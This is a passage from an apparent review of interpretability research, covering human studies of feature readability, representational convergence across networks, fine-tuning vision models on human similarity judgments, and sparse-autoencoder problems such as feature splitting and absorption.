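These experiments show that people find disentangled variables easier to use when the variables are familiar. They can't separate the benefit of disentangling from the benefit of matching human concepts, because size, rotation and position are both independent and familiar. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) describes how an independent factor could fail to match a familiar concept. The best independent factor for predicting share prices might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. People would probably find three separate variables easier to interpret, even if the combined one predicted prices better. Ross and colleagues did not test a case like this.

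### Reading the features of language models

Studies in which people read language-model features have been much smaller. Some recent ones used people mainly to check whether a language model could read the features instead. *C²R* (2026) did this with three annotators and 30 features, and *RouterInterp* (2026) had two people label each example.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested whether people could recognize what activates a feature without having to describe it. A reader saw five short texts, four of which activated the feature, and had to find the one that did not. Across 56 features from a small language model, readers were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% when the four texts were among those that activated the feature most strongly, so weaker responses were harder to read here too. Readers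 scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. The readers were the researchers, who knew far more about such features than most people.

Paulo and Belrose argue that a feature can be interpretable even if nobody can briefly say what it means, as long as people can tell which texts activate it. This challenges the first step of the matching argument, in which a reader translates a feature into concepts she already has. The person who understood a slider but had no word for it is a similar case. However, the text that did not belong came from examples that activated other features, so it may often have been about something quite different. A reader could then find it with only a rough idea of the feature.

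*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a test in which readers got a written explanation of a feature and chose which of two texts activated it. The texts had similar meanings, which made resemblance less useful as a cue. Three people judged 50 features each. With the best method for writing explanations, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 features, when guessing would have given 25. Existing words were therefore enough to distinguish many close cases. But the activating texts all produced strong responses, which are the easiest kind to predict, and the other texts produced none.

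## Whether networks share human category levels, and whether training can supply them

Colin and colleagues found hints that people understand a model's features more easily when its representations match human judgments of broad similarity. Networks might develop this match by learning about the same world as people. If they don't, engineers might be able to train them to.

### Reasons to expect a match without help

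In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a very general case that networks would match human levels of abstraction without being trained to do so. He claims that for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains the information that is relevant far away from it. For example, a spaniel contains more than 10²⁶ atoms, but someone across the lawn can predict most of what she will see of it from its position, posture and coat. Wentworth also claims that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide variety of minds and learning systems would learn approximately the same ones.

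Wentworth and David Lorell later worked out conditions under which two learners must find the same summary. Let X₁ and X₂ be separate observations, such as views of a dog from the left and from the right. A summary Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough by itself to work out Λ.

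Suppose a network has a natural summary Λ, a person has a natural summary Λ′, and both assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂. Each observation reveals Λ′, so any uncertainty about Λ′ left after learning Λ would be information that the two observations still shared. Therefore H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0, and Λ determines Λ′. The same argument works in reverse, so the two summaries contain the same information.

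This proof isn't enough for someone trying to read the network. It doesn't show that natural summaries exist for most things, and it allows the network to store a summary in any reversible code, including the shuffled codes that Marconato and colleagues rule out. It also doesn't determine the level of abstraction, because how broad a summary is depends on which observations the learner has to connect. For example, two spaniels share everything typical of spaniels, but a spaniel and a poodle share only what is typical of dogs.

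In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find them, and that deep networks favour simple solutions. To test this, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models.

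Networks could still converge on one another without converging on people, as they would in the final part of Olah's curve. A network may also match people better at some levels than at others. *MAME*, a study of images that differ physically but look alike to people, reports that models align well with people on high-level image features but differ from them in low-level processing.

### How much of the convergence survives correction

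Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Suppose two networks each represent *n* items, using *d* numbers per item. If their representations are unrelated, the expected value of one popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), grows roughly in proportion to *d/n*, so wider networks get higher scores on the same number of items.

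Depth adds a second distortion because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a spaniel might go with a caption about a bridge. They recomputed the final score each time, including the search for the best pair of layers. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

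s_cal = max((s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0)

If the raw score is 0.5, the maximum is 1 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after it, and the corrected scores no longer rose systematically with size. A measure of local neighbourhoods kept its correlation of about 0.85. For each image, it finds the ten nearest images in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to the image's caption in the language model, then counts how many items appear in both lists. Unrelated models of any width would share about 1% of neighbours (10/1,023).

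Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

The surviving evidence of convergence concerns local neighbourhoods, which are less helpful than the larger layout for studying human category levels. Neighbourhoods can show that a spaniel belongs with a setter, but whether dogs as a group belong nearer to fish than to ferns depends on the larger layout, where the evidence of convergence is weakest. Even neighbourhoods match narrow categories only loosely, because a spaniel's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 varied images might well include a cat or a horse.

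A network state that occurs for spaniels and, in poor light, for foxes might represent "spaniel" or "spaniel or fox". Philosophers call this the "disjunction problem". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation cannot settle it, and that the Platonic hypothesis therefore risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. The problem is less serious for someone who only wants to predict when the state occurs, because "spaniel or fox" gives the right predictions whatever the state represents.

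### The parts that vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked what the shared parts of representations contain. They measured how similarly each of 162 vision models represented every pair of photographs in a set of 22,248, which covered 1,854 kinds of object. They then split each model's table of similarities S into 50 dimensions by finding a table of non-negative weights W such that S ≈ WWᵀ. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight, so one dimension might give high weights to photographs of animals and another to photographs of red things.

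The researchers measured how universal each dimension was by pairing the dimensions of each model one-to-one with those of every other model and averaging each dimension's squared cosine similarity with its partners. After a correction for chance, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Crowd workers then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 dimensions and said whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither.

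People could find nothing in common in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% captured an object or concept, sometimes together with a visual appearance. No difference in architecture, training objective, training data, size or performance explained why some models had more universal dimensions than others, but models with more of them predicted human similarity judgments better.

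This is good evidence that what networks share tends to make sense to people, but the shared dimensions are only part of what networks represent. The dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its similarities as the universal ones did, so a large part of each model's organisation may be both idiosyncratic and hard to read. The readability test was also easier than tests in which volunteers predict a feature's response to a new photograph, because a person can see that 64 pictures all show food without knowing which other pictures would get a high weight.

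### Matching single units to labelled regions

Mahner and colleagues' dimensions describe a model's similarities and need not correspond to single neurons. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues had tested neurons one at a time in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. They then scored each unit of a convolutional layer against each concept by dividing the area shared by the unit's activation and the labelled concept by their combined area. Mu and Andreas later used the same measure for their formulas.

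If a unit is active over 10,000 pixels and "dog" covers 40,000, with 6,000 pixels in both, the score is 6,000/44,000, or 0.14. A unit counted as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04.

The low threshold makes this a poor test of granularity. Suppose spaniels fill a tenth of the area labelled "dog" and the data have no label for spaniels. A perfect spaniel detector would score 0.1 for "dog" and count as a dog detector, even though it detects a narrower category.

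Bau and colleagues also rotated the representation in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of the old ones. The rotated representation was just as useful for classification, because the next layer can undo the rotation, but about 80% fewer concepts had a matching unit. A network can therefore succeed without its single units matching human concepts. Something about ordinary training had made the original units match more concepts than the rotated ones did.

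Colin and colleagues object that Network Dissection conflates a unit's interpretability with its alignment to a labelled concept. The method can also miss interpretable units that lack a label, such as Mu and Andreas's detector for vertical rails. Bau and colleagues did ask people to check whether the labels described the units, but approving a label does not show that a person can use it to predict the unit's response.

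### Following a model's confidence up a hierarchy

A network could have units for "spaniel", "dog" and "animal" without treating spaniels as dogs or dogs as animals. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to test such relations in *Abstraction Alignment*. They start with an existing human hierarchy, such as WordNet, a database that groups words for specific things under words for broader ones. They assign the model's probability for each possible answer to the matching entry, then add the probabilities from the bottom up, so the value for "flower", for example, is the sum of the values for orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips.

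If a model mostly confuses things that people group together, its uncertainty should shrink at the next level up. Boggust and colleagues measure uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ *v* log *v*, where the *v* are the values at one level. They call the drop in entropy from one level to the next the "abstraction match". In three photographs they describe, an image classifier split its confidence roughly 60%, 20% and 20%. If those values are exact and the shark gets 60%, the results in bits are as follows.

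| The model hesitates between | Split one level up | Entropy below | Entropy above | Abstraction match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three kinds of tree | 100% trees | 1.37 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Shark, whale and dolphin | 60% fish, 40% aquatic mammals | 1.37 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Three things from unrelated groups | 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0 |

The model's uncertainty is the same in all three cases. In the first, the general category is right and only the species is uncertain. The second is harder to judge because whales and sharks look alike, but the hierarchy separates them on biological grounds. In the third, the model may have grouped elephants with mushrooms because both are grey.

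The second metric, concept co-confusion, measures how often and how evenly a model divides its confidence between two particular concepts. It equals 1 if the split is always 50–50, 0.97 if it is always 60–40, and 0.47 if it is always 90–10. The third, subgraph preference, compares two parts of the hierarchy and counts how often the highest value lies in the first part. A researcher can use it to test whether a model tends to give specific answers rather than general ones.

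Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, which the dataset's creators had grouped into 20 broader categories. In nearly half of all cases, the network's confidence was concentrated in one class or one broader category, but these cases included only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came when its confidence was spread across at least four unrelated concepts. The network did learn some human groupings. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to the broader category "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

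Merging categories can never increase entropy, so even a meaningless hierarchy would usually remove some uncertainty. But 74% is far more than one would expect from arbitrary groups of five classes, since any other class would have only a 4 in 99 chance of being in the correct class's group. Poor matches were sometimes due to flaws in the human hierarchy. For instance, each group had to contain exactly five classes, so the hierarchy split vehicles into two arbitrary sets.

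For language models, Boggust and colleagues used sentences such as "Lake Louise Ski Resort is located in", where "Alberta" is a specific answer and "Canada" a general one. When they compared only these two kinds of answer for locations, BERT-large preferred the specific one 42% of the time. When they compared every answer at least as specific as the label with every more general one, the figure rose to 97%. They conclude that language models strongly prefer specific answers, although GPT-2 did so only 45% of the time on the same test. The comparison may favour whichever side of the hierarchy has more words, because the metric uses only the highest value on each side.

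Adding the probabilities of related answers sometimes revealed knowledge that the top answer did not show. One model, asked for the profession of a composer known as Push Button, wrongly ranked "magician" first. But it spread its probability over kinds of artist, and "artist" was correct. The researchers who tried the method also found strange pairings, such as lawyers with painters, and suspected that these came from the training data.

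Medical experts then applied the method to the labels in a hospital dataset. They found that the dataset's classification of diseases did not always follow the World Health Organization's standards. They also found known faults in those standards, some of which the organization had recently addressed. An official hierarchy is therefore a useful but fallible proxy for human categories. The method also uses the model's outputs as a proxy for its internal representations, but a model could make very humanlike mistakes even if its individual features were uninterpretable.

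### Compression in language models and in people

Psychologists have long suspected that people settle on a level of abstraction because it balances economy against detail. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani and colleagues asked whether language models strike the same balance. They scored a way of grouping items by

L = I(X; C) + βD

The first term is the information that an item's category C carries about which item X it is. For 64 animals, this is 0 bits with a single category, 3 bits with eight equal categories, and 6 bits with a separate category for each animal. The second term, D, measures how much the items in a category vary, and β sets how much that variation counts. Broad categories keep the first term low but raise the second.

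Shani and colleagues took human categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's, and compared them with automatic groupings of the models' representations of the same words. The models' groups agreed with the human categories well above chance, but the models were poor at finer distinctions, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groups also scored better than the human categories on L, which the researchers take as a sign that models compress aggressively while people keep nuance that is useful in context.

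I(X; C) and D don't measure how well categories serve the purposes people use them for, so a worse score doesn't mean that human categories are inefficient for those purposes. Part of the difference may also come from the measure, because automatic grouping looks for clusters whose members lie close together in the model's own space, and D rewards that closeness. The agreement on broad categories is therefore the more secure finding. The results also show that a network can share our broad categories and still arrange their members differently.

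### Teaching vision models the coarse levels

Vision models have more trouble with broad relations. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested them with sets of three photographs, from which a person or model picks the odd one out. In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, Lampinen and Greff (2025) give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

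The THINGS dataset already held 4.7 million such judgments from 12,340 people, but it covers only 1,854 photographs. A large model trained directly on so few photographs soon overfits and loses skills it had already learned. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore used the judgments to build a teacher model, then used the teacher to train other models.

**Modelling the human judgments.** They began with a large version of SigLIP and left its weights alone. On top they trained a single linear step, x′ = Wx + b, that changes the representation *x* of each photograph. The similarity of photographs *i* and *j* is then Sᵢⱼ = x′ᵢ · x′ⱼ, and the probability that *i* and *j* are the most alike of three photographs is

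e^(Sᵢⱼ) / (e^(Sᵢⱼ) + e^(Sᵢₖ) + e^(Sⱼₖ))

If the similarity is 3 for the cat and the fox and 1 for each of the other two pairs, the teacher gives the cat and the fox a probability of about 79% of being the most similar pair, which makes the starfish the likely odd one out.

They trained the step to reproduce both the answers people chose and how divided people were, using an existing statistical model that estimates the uncertainty behind human choices. A penalty kept *W* close to a plain rescaling so that photographs would keep their nearest neighbours. The teacher's agreement with human choices on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. The maximum possible is about 66.7%, because people disagree with one another.

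To make a large training set, the researchers next ran the teacher on about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and sorted its representations into 500 clusters. They drew ten million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set. They called the result AligNet. No human judged these sets, so AligNet contains the teacher's errors as well as its approximation of human judgment.

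**Fine-tuning the other models.** Finally, they adjusted the weights of several vision models, the students, to bring their probabilities *q* closer to the teacher's probabilities *p*. The training minimised

Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

averaging the first term over many sets. That term is zero when student and teacher agree. If a student gave the cat and the fox only 20% and the fox and the starfish 70%, it would be about 0.88. The second term penalises moving the student's weights θ far from their original values θ*, which helps to preserve what it already knew.

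### Gains at each level

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected the Levels judgments from 473 people. Each set has three photographs, drawn from three categories (coarse), one category (fine) or two categories (class boundary). The scores below show how often models picked the same photograph as most people did, where guessing would give 33%.

| Type of set | Models before | Models after | One person against the majority |
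|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Performance improved most on the coarse sets. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B, a classifier trained on human labels, had barely beaten chance on these. Afterwards, every student agreed with the majority more often than an individual person typically did. This is possible because people disagree in idiosyncratic ways, while the teacher had learned from millions of pooled answers.

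The classifiers had little room to improve on class boundaries, since their original training had taught them to separate classes. The largest, ViT-L, already scored 93.7%. Training on human labels had evidently taught these models categories at one level, but not how those categories relate to one another. Most models improved on the fine sets, but DINOv1 stayed at 62.9%.

The students' uncertainty also became more human after fine-tuning. On coarse sets, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

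Similar gains appeared on older datasets in which people had rated pairs of pictures or arranged many pictures on a screen. In one case the correlation with human judgments rose more than fourteenfold, but it must have started below 0.07, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Language training alone did not close the gap. Two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as or slightly better on Levels than the better vision models had before fine-tuning.

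Distances between photographs in the students' representations changed in line with the levels Rosch described. Photographs from the same basic category usually moved closer together, those that shared only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. Before fine-tuning, ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits of similar colour or texture. Afterwards, it placed them near other animals. The students learned the hierarchy from similarity judgments and from how the clusters determined which photographs appeared together, without Muttenthaler and colleagues ever giving them one.

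### Gains on other tasks

Bengio and colleagues valued abstraction for its usefulness in prediction, and these experiments partly support this view. In the hardest test, models had to classify new photographs after seeing one labelled example of each class. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and for DINOv2 on photographs of pets it rose 2.7-fold. All the models also improved at classifying photographs from subgroups that were not in the training photographs, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and has to recognise others. On photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

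A lizard is only a useful example of "animal" if its representation lies near those of other animals, so it makes sense that coarse structure helps here, though eight of the 40 one-example comparisons showed no improvement. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgments contain errors and contradictions and may vary between individuals and cultures. Their models also don't account for context. A person choosing a pet and a person studying evolution might pick different odd ones out from the same three photographs.

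### Whether people can read the result

Fine-tuning on AligNet changes how a model's categories relate to one another, but it may not make the model easier to interpret. In a Max Planck Society press release, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), Lampinen, one of the researchers, calls the new representations "more human-like, and therefore more interpretable". This assumes that more human-like representations are more interpretable, which is what the matching argument is supposed to establish. The researchers measured agreement with human judgments and performance on tasks, but did not test whether people could interpret the model's features.

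A network can arrange categories exactly as people do whether or not any of its neurons is readable. The comparison between student and teacher depends only on similarities between photographs. If the rows of a table X are the representations, the similarities are XXᵀ, and (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ for any rotation Q. Rotating a student's representation would therefore leave its agreement with people unchanged, yet a rotation of this kind removed most of the units matched to human concepts in Network Dissection. A sparse autoencoder might still recover readable directions after a rotation, so a fair test would have to examine those as well as neurons.

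The ranking of the untuned models doesn't clearly support the idea that coarse-grained alignment makes features readable either. On the coarse sets in Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues' ViT-B classifier scored lowest and DINOv2 highest. In Colin and colleagues' reading tests, a ViT-B classifier did best and DINOv2 was among the worst. Yet Colin and colleagues found a positive correlation between readability and coarse Levels scores, so their ViT-B must have ranked much higher on those scores than Muttenthaler and colleagues' did. The two classifiers may have been trained differently, or the two groups may have measured alignment differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it weakens the case for the idea.

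None of the six models that Colin and colleagues studied had learned from human similarity judgments. In 2026, the researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously investigated how alignment with such judgments relates to the interpretability of features. Mahner and colleagues found that fine-tuning on AligNet raised the average universality of dimensions in eight of nine models, and that people could usually make sense of the most universal dimensions. The fine-tuned models may therefore have more readable dimensions, but this evidence is indirect because universality is only a proxy for readability.

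*LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) did collect people's opinions, but for a different kind of training, in which a large vision-language model helps correct a smaller model's reliance on irrelevant details. Eighteen people with a background in data science judged explanations of the models' decisions from before and after this training, and in 86% of cases found the later ones closer to what they expected. But an explanation can match people's expectations without helping them predict what a model will do, as the confident but mistaken readers of DINOv2 showed.

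Researchers could use existing models and tasks to test directly whether a human arrangement of categories makes features easier to read. Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their fine-tuned models, and they also trained comparison models without the human-like structure. Volunteers could do Colin and colleagues' pointing and describing tasks on features from the original, fine-tuned and comparison versions of the same network. If the human arrangement helps, volunteers should do best with the fine-tuned version.

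## Levels of detail in the features of language models

Many of the features in the reading experiments came from sparse autoencoders, whose settings partly determine how broad the features are. If a language model's features seem narrower than human concepts, the cause may be the autoencoder rather than the model.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has a list of activations, *h*. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns *h* into a list *z* of feature activations, none of them negative and most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, has a direction *d*ⱼ for each feature and adds up the active ones to get a reconstruction, ĥ = Σ zⱼdⱼ plus a constant. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

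‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the objective of sparse coding, applied to activations. The second term is a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations, so a larger λ leads to fewer active features. Some newer designs replace this penalty with a limit on the number of active features. TopK autoencoders keep only the *k* strongest features for each token, while BatchTopK autoencoders keep an average of *k* per token, so some tokens can have more than others.

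How broad a sparse autoencoder's features are depends heavily on the size of its dictionary, which engineers choose in advance. Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity penalty specifies how broad a feature should be. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain why, using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. But if the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and all directions have length 1, the penalty for a blue square is 2 with the small dictionary and √2 (about 1.41) with the large one. Enlarging the dictionary can therefore replace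 "blue" and "square" with "blue square" without any change in the network.

### Broad features that split

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described a related effect that they called feature splitting. One of their small dictionaries had a single feature for base64, a code that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three features covered the same text. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encoded ordinary characters. Features for mathematical text likewise split into features for particular kinds of mathematics.

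Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple example of a split feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One dictionary had a feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", but none for the letter in general. To detect such splits automatically, they trained a classifier to recognise a first letter from a few features, then allowed it one more. They counted a split if the extra feature clearly improved the classifier. Splits were more common in dictionaries that allowed fewer active features per token.

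Splitting makes features more specific, but not necessarily harder to interpret. Chanin and colleagues point out that both features in the "L" pair are easy to identify, and that whether one feature or two is more useful may depend on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a good and a bad possible outcome for a feature that responds to "bank" in texts about both money and geography. In the good outcome, the feature splits into "investment bank" and "river bank", which are clearer than the original. In the bad one, the larger dictionary just has features that respond to the word "bank" wherever it appears.

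The greater risk is losing a general concept that the language model uses. If a feature for punctuation splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, a reader can name all three and still not realise that the model treats them alike. The general punctuation direction remains, but only as a part of each specific feature's direction.

### A feature that misses "short"

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to respond to some of the cases it appears to cover. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that seemed to respond to tokens starting with S. It detected them fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses or false alarms). But it did not respond to "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detected its first letter in the same activations. Another feature, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

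The feature for "short" had taken over part of the general feature's function. Compared with the general feature, its direction was only about a fifth as close to the probe's "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Switching it off made the model much less likely to name the correct first letter. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the part of the feature that lay along the probe's direction before switching it off.

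A small calculation shows why training favours absorption. Suppose 5% of tokens are "short" and another 20% are other words starting with S. These rates match a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, but are far from those of English. Suppose also that the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and have length 1. With separate features, the token "short" activates both at strength 1. With absorption, the "short" feature's direction becomes the sum of the two, and the S feature stays off for that token.

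| Token | Share of tokens | Penalty with separate features | Penalty with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Another word starting with S | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Anything else | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption lowers the total. But the combined direction has length √2, and designers usually fix every direction's length at 1. The "short" feature must then have an activation of about 1.41, which gives an average penalty of about 0.27, still less than 0.30.

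Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for a specific feature that never appears without its general one. If the specific feature absorbs a fraction δ of the general direction, the average penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is how often both properties are present and p₁₀ is how often only the general one is. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect.

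They also trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only with another, and it was partial when the data were less tidy. For example, when the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one, the general feature had an activation of 0.67 when both were present and 1 when it occurred alone.

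In real language models, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. Absorption was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one specific feature clearly takes its place.

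Absorption makes a feature harder to interpret. At the earlier rate of 10 bits per concept and 2 per connecting word, "starts with S" takes 10 bits and "starts with S and not 'short'" takes 22, with 12 more for every further exception. Someone who looks only at the strongest examples would miss the exceptions, choose the 10-bit description, and make wrong predictions. The model seems to have the general concept, since the probe finds it in "short" too. The mismatch with the human concept comes from the autoencoder.

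### Why no dictionary size is the correct one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Their experiments suggest that small dictionaries of a language model's features are incomplete and that large ones are not atomic. These results weaken some researchers' earlier hope that a large enough dictionary would reveal the model's true features.

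"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether an autoencoder's dictionary of features is complete, using eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. It adds features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measures the change in reconstruction error. A feature that reduces the error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increases it carries information the smaller dictionary already covered. Features tended to reduce the error when their directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary.

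By that standard, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no close counterpart in the 768-feature one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Where that feature was active, reconstruction error was higher than elsewhere by 0.59 for the smaller dictionary and 0.29 for the larger one. Small dictionaries therefore miss some things altogether, as well as describing others more coarsely.

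To test whether features could be broken into smaller ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions from a dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. The parts of "Albert Einstein" included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Those of "Rugby" included sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland. The parts resembled the features of smaller dictionaries trained directly on the model.

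The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so the model may often have needed only a rough match between the descriptions and the original feature.

A feature does not have to be atomic for people to understand it. "Einstein" and "dog" are both useful human concepts, even though they have parts. The experiments do undermine the idea that an autoencoder can reveal which level of detail a language model uses. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. People also choose a level of detail to suit their purposes, as when a breeder says "spaniel" and a passer-by says "dog", but with an autoencoder, an engineer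 makes the choice before anyone reads the features.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, although broader clusters of meaning may be more stable. Some ambiguity is mathematically expected because, if directions overlap substantially, several sparse combinations can add up to the same activations, and the objective may not single out the one the model uses. In 2026, Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this ambiguity by adjusting the language model together with its autoencoder and forcing the feature directions to be perpendicular. This may give a more reliable description, but it describes the adjusted model rather than the original.

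### Training several levels at once

If one dictionary size gives one level of detail, an obvious remedy is to train several sizes together. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with nested dictionaries, named after Russian dolls. Their main version had 65,536 features. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, then the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The training objective adds up the errors:

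Σₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, and a BatchTopK limit keeps the features sparse.

An example from a small model trained on children's stories shows why this helps. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 features, "Lily" and "Sue" had their own features, and the general one no longer responded to them. In a nested dictionary, the early features have to reconstruct "Lily" without a later "Lily" feature, so their reconstruction would be worse if the general feature didn't respond to the name. The nested version kept a general feature that covered female words, names included, along with specific features for names.

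Bussmann and colleagues then compared nested dictionaries with ordinary BatchTopK ones on Gemma 2 2B, using first letters to measure absorption and splitting. The results below are for an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | Nested | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activations explained | 70% | 72% |

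The nested dictionaries took about 50% longer to train, but they were better at isolating concepts, so removing the features for one category interfered less with recognizing others. On most measures, their performance held steady or improved as they grew, while other designs often got worse.

This is good evidence that much of the absorption comes from the training objective and that engineers can prevent it. However, the method doesn't discover the language model's own levels, because engineers choose the number and size of the nested dictionaries. Its objective also doesn't protect a general feature from absorption by a specific one in the same block, such as when both are among the first 2,048 features. First letters are also an unusually clear hierarchy, without the disputed boundaries of categories such as "sarcasm".

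Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time, and compressed them into 100 dimensions. Some features were common and others extremely rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three, including the nested design, recovered 7–9%.

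The autoencoders found almost nothing except the most common features. This could be another way the tool affects the level of abstraction, since a broad property such as "animal" occurs more often than a narrow one such as "spaniel". The test was not designed to show the benefits of nesting, though. Its features occurred independently, so the nested dictionaries had no hierarchy to preserve.

### Descriptions that language models write and grade

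Tens of thousands of features are too many to describe by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. They collect texts that activate a feature, mark the tokens where it is active and ask the model for a short description. They then give a model the description and some new texts and ask it to predict how the feature responds, and they score the description by how accurate the predictions are.

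The prediction task can be set in several ways. In simulation, the model estimates how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between its estimates and the true activations. In detection, it identifies which texts contain a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it is given texts with some tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting fits the description. Fuzzing takes much less compute than simulation, and their scores are correlated.

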